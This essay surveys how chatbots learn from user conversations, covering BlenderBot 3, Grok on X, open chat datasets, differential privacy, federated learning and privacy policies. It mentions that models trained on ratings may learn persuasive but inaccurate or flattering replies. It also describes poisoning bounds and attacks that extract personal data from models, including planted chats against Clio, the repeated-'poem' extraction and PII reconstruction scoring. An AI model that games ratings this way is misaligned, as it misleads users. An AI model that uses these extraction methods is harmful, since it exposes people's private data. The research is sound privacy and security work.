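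Few bystanders take part outside a system like this. Bobek and colleagues studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months of answering posts on X. The median reply had 44 views and no replies, likes or reposts. Of the posts people asked Grok about, 4.9 per cent received a Community Note, and raters found fewer than a fifth of those notes helpful. Helpful notes typically appeared 21 hours after the post, while Grok usually answered questions within three minutes. The notes were about the posts themselves, so corrections of Grok's answers may have been rarer still.

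A company can therefore infer very little from silence about whether an answer was right. Bobek and colleagues cite work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5 per cent of the time. A model trained on every unchallenged reply as if it were correct would learn many of its own mistakes.

Even attentive raters may find an inaccurate note helpful. Li, De and colleagues warn that a model trained on helpfulness scores could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or converge on a bland, inoffensive style. It could also produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate. Allen and colleagues found in 2024 that 97 per cent of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is reassuring about the raters, but X did not yet allow AI writers, so the finding doesn't show how well raters would resist a model trained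 to win their approval.

### BlenderBot 3, an open website and published chats

In August 2022, Meta put its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that conversations with paid workers are easy to release but expensive to collect, and may not reflect what ordinary users want. Companies with real users often kept their data private. Meta planned to publish the chatbot's conversations so that other researchers could study how a chatbot might improve through use.

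Any adult in the United States could talk to the bot after agreeing that Meta might release the chats for research. Users promised not to enter personal information, and Meta took steps to remove identifying details. Users could also exclude a particular conversation by unticking a box. They could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down brought up a list of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical".

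All the chats were one-to-one, so the experiment tested open access and published data, but not conversation in front of an audience. Meta trained new versions of the bot on large batches of past conversations, so the bot did not learn while people talked to it.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that Meta had collected more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, a threshold they call relatively arbitrary. About 70 per cent of the conversations were standard and 30 per cent adversarial. Paid workers then judged a sample of about 13,000 messages, with three people rating each one.

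| Messages | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages rated good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Users' messages rated inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's messages rated good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot's messages rated inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The bot thus did better than its users in both groups. The users knew that strangers might read their conversations, so expecting an audience didn't make everyone polite. But these readers would come later and not know who had written the messages, which is very different from arguing under one's own name.

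Publicity also changed the data. Before the launch, Meta had recruited a small number of people through advertisements, and their conversations were much less hostile. After press coverage and social media posts about the bot, many visitors wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. Training data from an open channel may therefore partly reflect recent news about the company that runs it.

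### How Meta trained BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues first tried the simplest uses of the data on a small version of the bot. Training it to imitate users' messages made it worse, and training it to imitate all of the bot's past messages helped only slightly. Training directly on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs brought no significant gain, because users had rated fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages. So the researchers needed a reward model to rate the rest.

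A reward model trained on 94,428 user reactions agreed with the paid workers 80.7 per cent of the time. One trained on 22,928 of the paid workers' judgements reached 88.8 per cent, and adding reactions from users, with unreliable users removed, raised this only to 89.2 per cent. The test favoured the paid judgements because it measured agreement with paid workers. Still, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often conflicted with the workers' views. Of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical, the workers rated 53 per cent as good.

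To retrain the full-size bot, Meta had the reward model and a safety classifier label the bot's past messages as good or bad. The new version learned to imitate the good ones. Training also made each word of a bad message less likely relative to another word the bot might plausibly have used. The retrained bot then wrote new replies, the reward model labelled those too, and Meta trained it again. After three rounds, paid workers rated 94.4 per cent of the responses from the new version, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the original.

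That is a large improvement, but the test used 213 conversations that Meta had selected as safe, so it shows little about how the bot handled hostile users. When Meta put the new version on the website, users liked 3.47 per cent of its messages, up from 2.12 per cent, and disliked 1.40 per cent, down from 1.63.

The results show that conversations from an open website can improve a chatbot when paid workers help to judge them. They don't show that public data is better than private data, because Meta could have trained the same bot while keeping the conversations secret. Publishing them gave others the chance to check the work and use the data.

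### What later collections added

Researchers now have much more open data. Yan and colleagues gathered 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude by searching the Internet Archive for links to shared chats. The conversations cover 95 languages and average 4.6 turns, more than twice the LMSYS average. Some records include sources and the model's visible reasoning, which older collections usually lack. *Search Arena* (2025) offers about 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes ShareLM, a browser plugin that lets people review and donate their own chats.

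This openness has allowed research that only AI providers could otherwise have done. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for instance, draws on 100,000 annotated WildChat conversations. RLHI, SLIFT and most other methods for learning from private chats also depended on published ones. Much of the evidence that private feedback is valuable therefore comes from people who agreed to share theirs.

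WildChat's users are not typical chatbot users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's conversations most resembled those of Copilot's heaviest users. By the end of the study period, 55 per cent of WildChat's tasks involved generating text, compared with 12 per cent of Copilot's. Simple factual questions made up 17 per cent of WildChat's tasks and 49 per cent of Copilot's. So the people missing from WildChat are largely casual users with quick questions. WildChat's users are also anonymous, so researchers can't tell which ages or occupations it leaves out.

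Datasets built from shared links also have gaps. English accounts for 62 per cent of ShareChat's conversations and Japanese for 18 per cent, while no other language reaches 3 per cent. Only 946 of the conversations are with Claude. Employees who use AI under a company contract are presumably rare in every open collection, since their employers would seldom let them publish the chats.

Collections of conversations still differ after their topics are balanced. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. When they matched pairs of collections by topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length, the classifier was still right in 75 to 83 per cent of cases, compared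 with 50 per cent for guessing. Developers use such data to build simulated users for testing assistants, and Suh and Chang found that the measured gap between two assistants could change substantially depending on which collection the simulated user was trained on.

Providers can draw a much better sample from their own records. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses 249,834 conversations chosen at random from two weeks of consumer Claude chats. Researchers can sometimes study such data even if it isn't published. Hicke analysed Copilot's conversations during an internship at Microsoft, and Vincent's project has a setting that lets approved researchers study a user's chats without making them public. This weakens the argument that data must be public to be useful for research. But Microsoft cannot release the Copilot conversations, so other researchers have to trust the analysis or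 repeat it on WildChat, as Hicke and Tomlinson did.

Public data can also come with restrictions. According to Miller and colleagues, X forbids developers from using its content or APIs to train or fine-tune foundation or frontier models. A rival company can therefore read posts on X but isn't allowed to train its models on them the way Grok is trained.

In the mini-book's *Introduction*, Vincent raises the opposite concern, that private labs might simply take any public data that proves useful. By default, Vincent's software attaches a request that nobody train generative AI on a chat without giving credit, but the project's user guide, *Public AI Data Flywheel*, acknowledges that such requests are not a technical barrier. The guide also warns contributors that if they later withdraw a chat, it may be impossible to delete copies others have made.

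## The case for keeping conversations out of the shared model

What a model has learned from a conversation is hard to take back, as are copies of a published chat. Supporters of the third view would avoid this problem by keeping conversations out of the shared model's weights, except for those of people who opt in. Some would also accept training on everyone's data if there were a strict limit on how much any one person's data could change the model.

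Apple says in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* that it doesn't use people's private data or interactions to train its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI features. Other developers usually train on such data by default, and King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) object in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that this default lacks users' consent.

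### Paid raters and opt-in panels

Paid raters know that their work will be used for training, and Meta needed far fewer judgements from raters than reactions from users to build a good reward model for BlenderBot 3. But every example costs money, and raters have to guess what a particular user wanted.

An opt-in panel is a group of users who agree to let a company study or train on their conversations. They bring their own problems, and the company can ask them later whether the advice worked. Anthropic already runs interview studies. Participants choose how the company may share their answers, and the company may combine those answers with aggregated summaries of their use of Claude.

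Volunteers aren't typical users, however, as WildChat showed. A company can recruit more casual users, but it still won't see the questions people ask only when they think nobody is reading. A volunteer's consent also doesn't cover other people mentioned in the chat, such as the tenant's landlord.

### How noise hides one person's data

A company can also count what people ask for without reading anyone's requests. Apple does this for Genmoji, which makes custom emoji from a description. It checks whether a certain fragment of text has appeared on randomly chosen devices whose owners have opted in. Each device sends either the true answer or a random one, and hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it.

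In a simplified version, each phone sends the true answer half the time and otherwise sends the result of a coin toss. If 10 per cent of people have typed "dinosaur", about 30 per cent of phones send a yes. The company knows that coin tosses alone would produce 25 per cent, so it can work back to the true figure. But a yes from one phone proves little about its owner, because phones whose owners never typed the word also send a yes a quarter of the time.

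Differential privacy is a general definition of this kind of protection. The user-level version compares a dataset *D* with *D′*, the same dataset after removing all of one user's data. A training method *M*, which includes some randomness, meets the definition if this holds for every set of possible outcomes *E*:

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. So one person's data can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. In the coin example, having typed the word triples the chance of a yes, from 25 to 75 per cent, so ε is about 1.1.

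Suppose that without the tenant's chats, training would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that reveals the tenant's address. Ignoring δ, including the chats at ε = 1 could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. At ε = 8, it could rise by a factor of about 2,981, to 0.3 per cent. Or suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the tenant's chats were or weren't in the training data. After studying the finished model, they could be at most 73 per cent sure at ε = 1, but 99.97 per cent sure at ε = 8. These are upper limits, and a real model may leak much less.

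### Learning about use in aggregate

Apple uses the same idea to improve email summaries. It generates artificial emails on many topics and sends numerical descriptions of them to participating devices. Each device picks the description closest to a sample of its owner's recent emails, and Apple learns, with noise, which artificial emails devices pick most often. It can then train or test its models on similar artificial emails without collecting real emails.

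Google has tried a method that can handle longer texts. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google analyses transcripts from its Recorder app when users have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Phones encrypt the transcripts and upload them to secure hardware, where a small language model sorts them by topic. Google receives only noisy totals, with a user-level ε of 1 in the published example. Outsiders can inspect the code, which partly addresses the public camp's complaint about unverifiable claims.

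*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's tool for aggregate analysis, has no such mathematical guarantee. Language models summarise each chat without personal details, group similar chats, discard small groups and describe the rest. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that someone who plants chats in the data can make these descriptions expose another person's conversation. They attacked a local copy of the system, using invented medical chats as targets. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases.

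*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes how Anthropic has since let three outside research groups study Claude's use through this tool. Anthropic's auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors didn't consider that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, could plant chats to expose a user.

Google's alternative, Urania, adds noise when it groups chats and chooses keywords, and the language model that writes the summaries receives only the keywords. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted notes that Urania resisted the same attack much better, even at ε = 25. The formula allows a factor of 72 billion at that setting, so the protection must come mostly from how the system works. Knop and Liu (2025) report in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that Urania covered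 fewer topics as they lowered ε.

A company can use totals to find out what to fix, but they don't contain the right answers. If they showed that many people complain about dates in translated letters, the company could pay translators to write correct examples instead of using the tenant's letter, though users offer that expertise for free.

### Leaving the text on the phone

In on-device learning, each phone trains its own small set of extra weights on its owner's conversations, and the shared model stays the same. The tenant's phone could learn to put dates in bold. But the correction about sixty days would help nobody else, and one person's conversations contain few lessons. When Kongsilp trained small models every night, even correct lessons faded if there were too few of them.

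Federated learning lets many phones improve a shared model. The provider sends the current weights to a group of phones, and each phone trains a copy on its own text and sends back only the changes in the weights. Google uses this method for its phone keyboard, Gboard, as Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) describe in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*.

The changes can still leak what someone typed, as Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*. They set out a standard way to add user-level differential privacy. The server shrinks any phone's change that exceeds a fixed size *S*, adds up the changes from all *m* phones, and adds random noise in proportion to *S*:

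new weights = old weights + (1/m) × (sum of limited changes + noise)

No phone can then move the model by more than *S/m* in one round, and the noise hides much of that effect. By 2023, all of Google's neural models for predicting the next word in Gboard had differential privacy guarantees, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023).

Keyboard models are tiny, though. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that private federated systems on phones reliably train only models with about 10 million weights. The Llama model that Jin and colleagues trained with RLHI has 800 times as many.

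Memory is one obstacle. According to figures in *FedKRSO* (2026), retraining all of a model with 7 billion weights takes at least 58 GB of memory, and each device would have to send 14 GB of data per round. Training a small set of extra weights reduces both. But in a simulation of 200 devices in *CooperLLM* (2026), only a quarter had enough memory to do this for a model of that size, and only with short texts. Long conversations, which contain the most feedback, need far more memory. *SMELL* (2026) estimates about 145 GB for texts of 16,000 tokens.

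Smaller models are more practical for federated training. *FedGUI* (2026) found that this method improved models with up to about 2 billion weights, which fit on high-end phones. But a chatbot trained this way would learn mostly from people who own expensive phones. Its developers would also have more trouble tracing mistakes, since they could not read the text behind a bad update.

### How many accounts it takes to break the limit

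User-level differential privacy also limits sabotage, because the definition applies to whatever a user contributes, including text written to mislead the model. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved this in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* for attackers who alter some of the training examples. They measured how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. If δ is zero, altering *k* examples cannot reduce that distance below e^(−kε) times its original value. Cutting it to a thousandth therefore takes at least seven examples at ε = 1, but one might be enough at ε = 8.

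Xie and colleagues proved similar limits for hostile users in federated learning. If *k* accounts act together, their combined limit is *k*ε. Suppose an honestly trained model has a one-in-a-million chance of recommending a particular fraudulent law firm to tenants. At ε = 1, one hostile account could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million, and ten could raise it to at most about 2.2 per cent. With fourteen accounts, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and so no longer restricts the outcome. At ε = 8, this happens with two accounts. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of about 12,800 for ten accounts at ε = 1.

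Real attacks may achieve less than the theoretical maximum. Ma and colleagues' attacks fell short of it, though they worked once they could alter enough examples. But the limit depends on the provider counting people correctly. Someone with ten free accounts counts as ten users unless the company checks identities, which requires collecting more personal data.

Frequent updates weaken the guarantee too. Knop and Liu explain that two analyses of the same data, each with a limit of ε, have a combined limit of 2ε. If a company updated its model every week at ε = 1 and used the tenant's chats each time, the limit would add up to 52 after a year. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the guarantee still weakens as the model keeps learning from the same people.

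Xie and colleagues found that adding noise to strengthen privacy always tightened the limit on an attack's success, but too much noise made the model worse and its correct predictions easier to overturn. Another approach is to split the data among several models and combine their outputs, so that a few bad examples affect only some of the models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that this cut the success rate of attacks from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent.

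### How good private models are now

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights trained from scratch with differential privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) compare its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The first three rows of the table come from the technical report, also called *VaultGemma* (2025). The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the articles' claims against Wikipedia.

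| Test, score in per cent | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Correct claims, AI articles | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

The science result is the most worrying. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was not trained on those articles, yet it wrote about the topics as accurately as VaultGemma, whose training data probably included them. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which was also trained with newer methods.

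VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens, not all of a user's writing. If one person's writing filled ten passages, the combined limit would be ε = 20, which would allow that writing to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 485 million. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that a user-level guarantee would be better where a company knows which data belong to whom, as it does with chats. In practice, VaultGemma seems to memorise very little. Google gave it the openings of about a million training passages, and it did not reproduce the continuation of any of them, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some.

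Work on training from rewards has also used narrower privacy guarantees. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects each prompt individually rather than all of a user's prompts together, and a regular user may send thousands.

Protecting whole users takes much more noise than protecting single examples, and the problem gets worse as models grow. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) reduced the noise by capping how many examples each person could contribute. In one version they set the cap at the median, which left out some data from the more active half of users. This may do little harm, since RLHI worked better with data from many people than from a few heavy users. Ganesh and Charles's private training improved their model, but the model had only 350 million weights. In *DP-SelFT* (May 2026), Wu still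 described the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial.

### The corrections that noise removes

People who want to train on private chats reply that noise removes the rare corrections they value most. Sinha and McKenna confirm that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one passage.

Ramesh and colleagues measured how often a fact must recur for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, going through the data 15 times. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none. In a larger test, they trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on new Wikipedia articles and had it write about the same topics. On AI topics, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct after ordinary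 training and 31.6 per cent after training at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9 per cent without training on the articles, so private training apparently taught it nothing useful about those topics.

The test with invented facts was tiny, and a large service could do better by averaging over many more people, which makes the noise small compared with a lesson that thousands of users teach. But averaging doesn't help the model learn a correction that only one person makes, because that person's share of the average shrinks too.

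Supporters of the limit can answer that many rare corrections should stay out of the shared model anyway. The tenant's correction contains two lessons. The first, that this letter gives sixty days, is useless to strangers and might identify the tenant. The second is to copy numbers carefully when translating, and enough people will make similar complaints for the model to learn it despite the noise.

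This answer works less well for experts. Suppose one nurse notices that a chatbot gives a dangerous dose of a rarely used drug. The limit would suppress the nurse's correction just as it would suppress someone's attempt to plant a false dose. The nurse could still report the mistake, and a paid pharmacist could check it and write a correct example for training. This would protect everyone else's chats, but it works only if people report what they notice.

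Supporters of public channels object that hiding public posts from the model protects little, because the people who wrote them have already shown them to strangers. It also makes audits harder, because if removing any one conversation barely changes the model, nobody can find the conversation that gave it a habit such as putting dates in bold. A cap on each person's influence would still be useful in a public channel, where strangers can post as often as they like.

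## What privacy is lost in each channel

Adding noise during training limits what a model can reveal about one person, but the company that collected the conversation still has the text. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to reply to a landlord and mentions that the rent is late because of a stay in a psychiatric hospital. An employee or contractor might read that. While the company stores it, someone might steal it, buy it or get a court order for it. A model trained on the chat might repeat it to a stranger, or someone might infer it from other things the tenant wrote.

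People often tell chatbots sensitive information. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the US, and 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed their health with a chatbot, and more than a third their finances.

### The people who read chats

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents and real prompts to describe how hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rate the replies. The documents show contractors teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Training on thumbs-ups alone can reward flattery, so users get something in return for this loss of privacy.

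The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read a chat, but it has acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company uses a model called Privacy Filter for this, and that its documentation warns the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. The contractors can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. A contractor who opened a harmless question from the tenant about recycling might therefore learn about the hospital from an older chat.

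Other companies have had similar problems. King and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

One person who works with the ChatGPT prompts doubted that users know about the reviewers: "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere". When 404 Media, the news site that published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it tells users, the company answered only after publication, by pointing to a help page. But King and colleagues had found in 2025 that OpenAI disclosed human review in its documents, though where few people would look, and advised users not to enter anything they wouldn't want others to see. Anthropic also has people review chats from users whose training setting is on, and says it removes account identifiers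 first.

When a contractor reads a public exchange with Grok, the person who wrote it loses much less privacy than if the contractor had read a private chat, because anyone on X could already read the exchange.

### What the privacy policies allow

King and colleagues collected 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to other policies. They also opened new accounts to see which documents each chatbot showed its users. They then sorted the provisions by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second researcher checked each person's work.

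All six companies appeared to train on chats by default. This was least certain for Amazon, because its written policies didn't mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. The other three deleted ordinary chats after a set time but appeared to keep some for longer, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. Only Microsoft described removing specific identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

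Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so only if teenagers opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI didn't mention treating teenagers differently, so King and colleagues inferred that they probably trained on these chats by default. The evidence on Amazon is again less clear, because the paper's text says Amazon allows teenage accounts while one of its tables says Amazon doesn't. Microsoft collected teenagers' chats but didn't train on them. Anthropic barred people under 18 but didn't verify their ages.

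King and colleagues argue that a default setting is poor evidence of consent, because most people never change it and children can't legally consent. They also criticise the label on OpenAI's training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", for making users feel guilty about refusing.

They recommend that the US pass a federal privacy law and require companies to get users' permission before training on their chats. They also want developers to filter personal information from chats by default, explain their practices more clearly and adopt more methods that protect privacy. Asking permission would address the consent problem most directly, but the company would learn only from users who agreed. Filtering would help less with the tenant's chat, because a neighbour might recognise the tenant from the hospital stay and the late rent alone.

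The policies show what the companies have reserved the right to do, which matters most when a company changes owners. They don't show what the companies actually do, and several policies changed during the study.

### Stored chats, courts and new owners

Companies often keep a chat for longer if the user allows training. Anthropic keeps it for five years instead of 30 days, which leaves it exposed to theft or legal demands for about sixty times as long.

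Software bugs can expose stored chats even when nobody steals them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. A title such as "Late rent after hospital stay" would be enough to reveal the tenant's secret.

Courts can also demand chats. *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that the company could have to produce users' most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit. By then a federal court in New York had already ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. That order ended in September 2025, but the court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from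 users who were not parties to the case.

The sale of Character.AI shows how chats can change owners. Its users talk to AI characters, some of which play therapists or doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In November it signed a $10 million contract to sell its app, models, brand and users' chats to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed three days earlier. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users for consent again. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about users' consent would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy rules after that.

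Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale included more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats include discussions of self-harm and eating disorders. Each chat comes with the user's profile and IP address, and some come with a risk score that the company assigned to the user. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. The states argued that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data.

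On December 2 the company named Smirks and Pangs the winner of the auction, with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied selling data to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but that no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer. The court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close it around December 31.

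Character.AI's defence is partly reasonable, because many users presumably want to keep their chats. But they told their secrets to one company and will now have to trust another. The exclusion of minors also probably depends on the ages people gave when they signed up, so it may not protect a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20.

### What a trained model can repeat

Researchers have measured how much personal information they can recover from models after fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples.

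In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked bots that help people book restaurants and hotels. These bots learn to write a running summary of what the user wants, including details such as a time or a phone number. The researchers gave the bot only the opening words of a summary and had it generate many complete ones. They then ranked these by how likely each was to come from the training data, correcting for phrases the bot assigns high probability to in any conversation, and checked the top 100.

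At best, 67 per cent of the individual details and 26 per cent of the full summaries matched real training data. When the attackers supplied part of a genuine summary, the best results rose to 100 per cent for individual details and over 70 per cent for longer combinations. These figures are shares of the attackers' best guesses, so they don't mean that the bots leaked most of their training data.

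These bots were trained to write summaries, not to imitate the users' messages, and Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody could extract the messages themselves. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) suggests that this protection is unreliable. Its experiments recovered some personal details that appeared only in the text given to a model, not in the answers it learned to write. Fine-tuning made more details recoverable from models with under 4 billion weights. It didn't do so consistently for models with 8 to 12 billion, though those revealed more personal information even before fine-tuning.

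An attacker may also be looking for one particular person. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations containing invented email addresses, cities and dates of birth. Their attack collects many possible answers and, roughly speaking, ranks them by this difference:

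score = log P(answer | what the attacker knows about the person) − log P(answer | a general prompt)

Suppose the attacker wants the tenant's date of birth. After the general prompt "The date of birth is", the model gives 1 January 1990 a probability of 2 per cent and the tenant's real date 0.01 per cent. After a prompt with the tenant's name and a few words about the dispute, the probabilities are 2.2 and 1 per cent. The wrong date is still more probable, but the attack ranks the real one first because its probability rose a hundredfold. Furukawa and Oprea found that even limited knowledge of someone's situation could make the attack substantially more successful. The landlord, who knows the tenant's name and the history of the dispute, would be well placed to try it.

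None of these experiments tested a production chatbot that had learned from its own users' chats. The attacks on the booking bots and the medical and legal models needed the probability of each word, which ordinary chat windows don't show. Other attacks need only the model's replies. For example, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports prompting the open model GPT-J 5,000 times with a blank email header. The replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its original training data.

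Production models can leak training data as well. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which ChatGPT was told to repeat the word "poem" endlessly, until it stopped behaving like a chatbot and produced passages from its training data. Researchers could confirm only passages from the public web, so the attack didn't show that users' chats leak. Outsiders can't easily test for that because they don't know which chats a company trained on. A company could test its own model by giving it the openings of users' chats and checking whether it reproduces the rest, as Google did with VaultGemma's training passages.

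Memorisation therefore poses a real but unmeasured risk to the tenant, probably smaller than the risk from human reviewers, who already read these chats. If a model repeated one of the tenant's public posts, it would usually reveal something a search engine could also find.

### What others can infer

Someone may learn about the hospital stay even if nobody leaks the chat that mentions it. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), King describes someone who asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes. The company's systems might classify the person as having poor health, show them ads for medication and eventually let the information reach an insurer. The scenario is hypothetical, but the advertising part is plausible at Meta, since Facebook's policy allows the company to use AI chats to personalise ads.

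Public posts are more exposed to inference, because anyone can collect years of them and give them to a model. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the comments of real Reddit users and asked it to guess details such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. The users had often given these details away indirectly, for instance by mentioning a local traffic rule. Removing names or addresses from public training data wouldn't prevent this kind of guess.

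### Why public posts still raise privacy questions

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum rejects the argument, made by supporters of public channels, that people who post in public have already given up their privacy. In her theory of contextual integrity, the norms of the setting where someone shared information still apply when it is passed on. Whether passing it on is acceptable depends on what it is, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to discuss it with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

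On this view, a public post isn't automatically available for every use. Suppose the tenant posts the landlord's letter on X and asks Grok to translate it. The tenant has accepted that strangers will read the question, but the landlord sent the letter to one person. If the letter gives the landlord's divorce as the reason for selling the building, training on it violates the landlord's expectations, whatever the tenant agreed to. Pasting the letter into a private chat also sends it to a company the landlord never dealt with, but fewer people can see it.

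Deleted posts raise a different problem because the author's wishes have changed. Someone who deletes an angry post the next morning allowed strangers to read it for a night. Meta's promise about deleted posts respects the decision to delete, but it can't cover copies that others have made, and there can be many. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found these shared chats on the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages. ShareChat, the research collection described earlier, came from the same archive. That source makes it valuable to researchers, but people who shared a chat with a friend probably didn't expect it to end up in a dataset.

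In 2025, thousands of people discovered that strangers could read chats they had thought were private. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations that a researcher had copied from the web. The collection included confidential contracts and people's attempts to understand their relationships. OpenAI told 404 Media that each user had chosen a chat to share and then ticked a box to let search engines find it. The company removed the feature, calling it a short-lived experiment. King and colleagues found that Amazon also let search engines index shared Nova chats, though without the users' names.

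Meta's AI app caused a similar problem in June 2025. Users could post their conversations to a public feed called Discover, and reporters found medical questions, legal troubles and home addresses there. Users had to choose to post, but many apparently didn't understand who would see their conversations.

Both companies could point to a button that users had pressed, but contextual integrity explains why that may not be enough. Someone who sends a friend a chat about a failing marriage accepts the norms of friendship, and an unclear checkbox is weak evidence that they also accepted the norms of a search engine.

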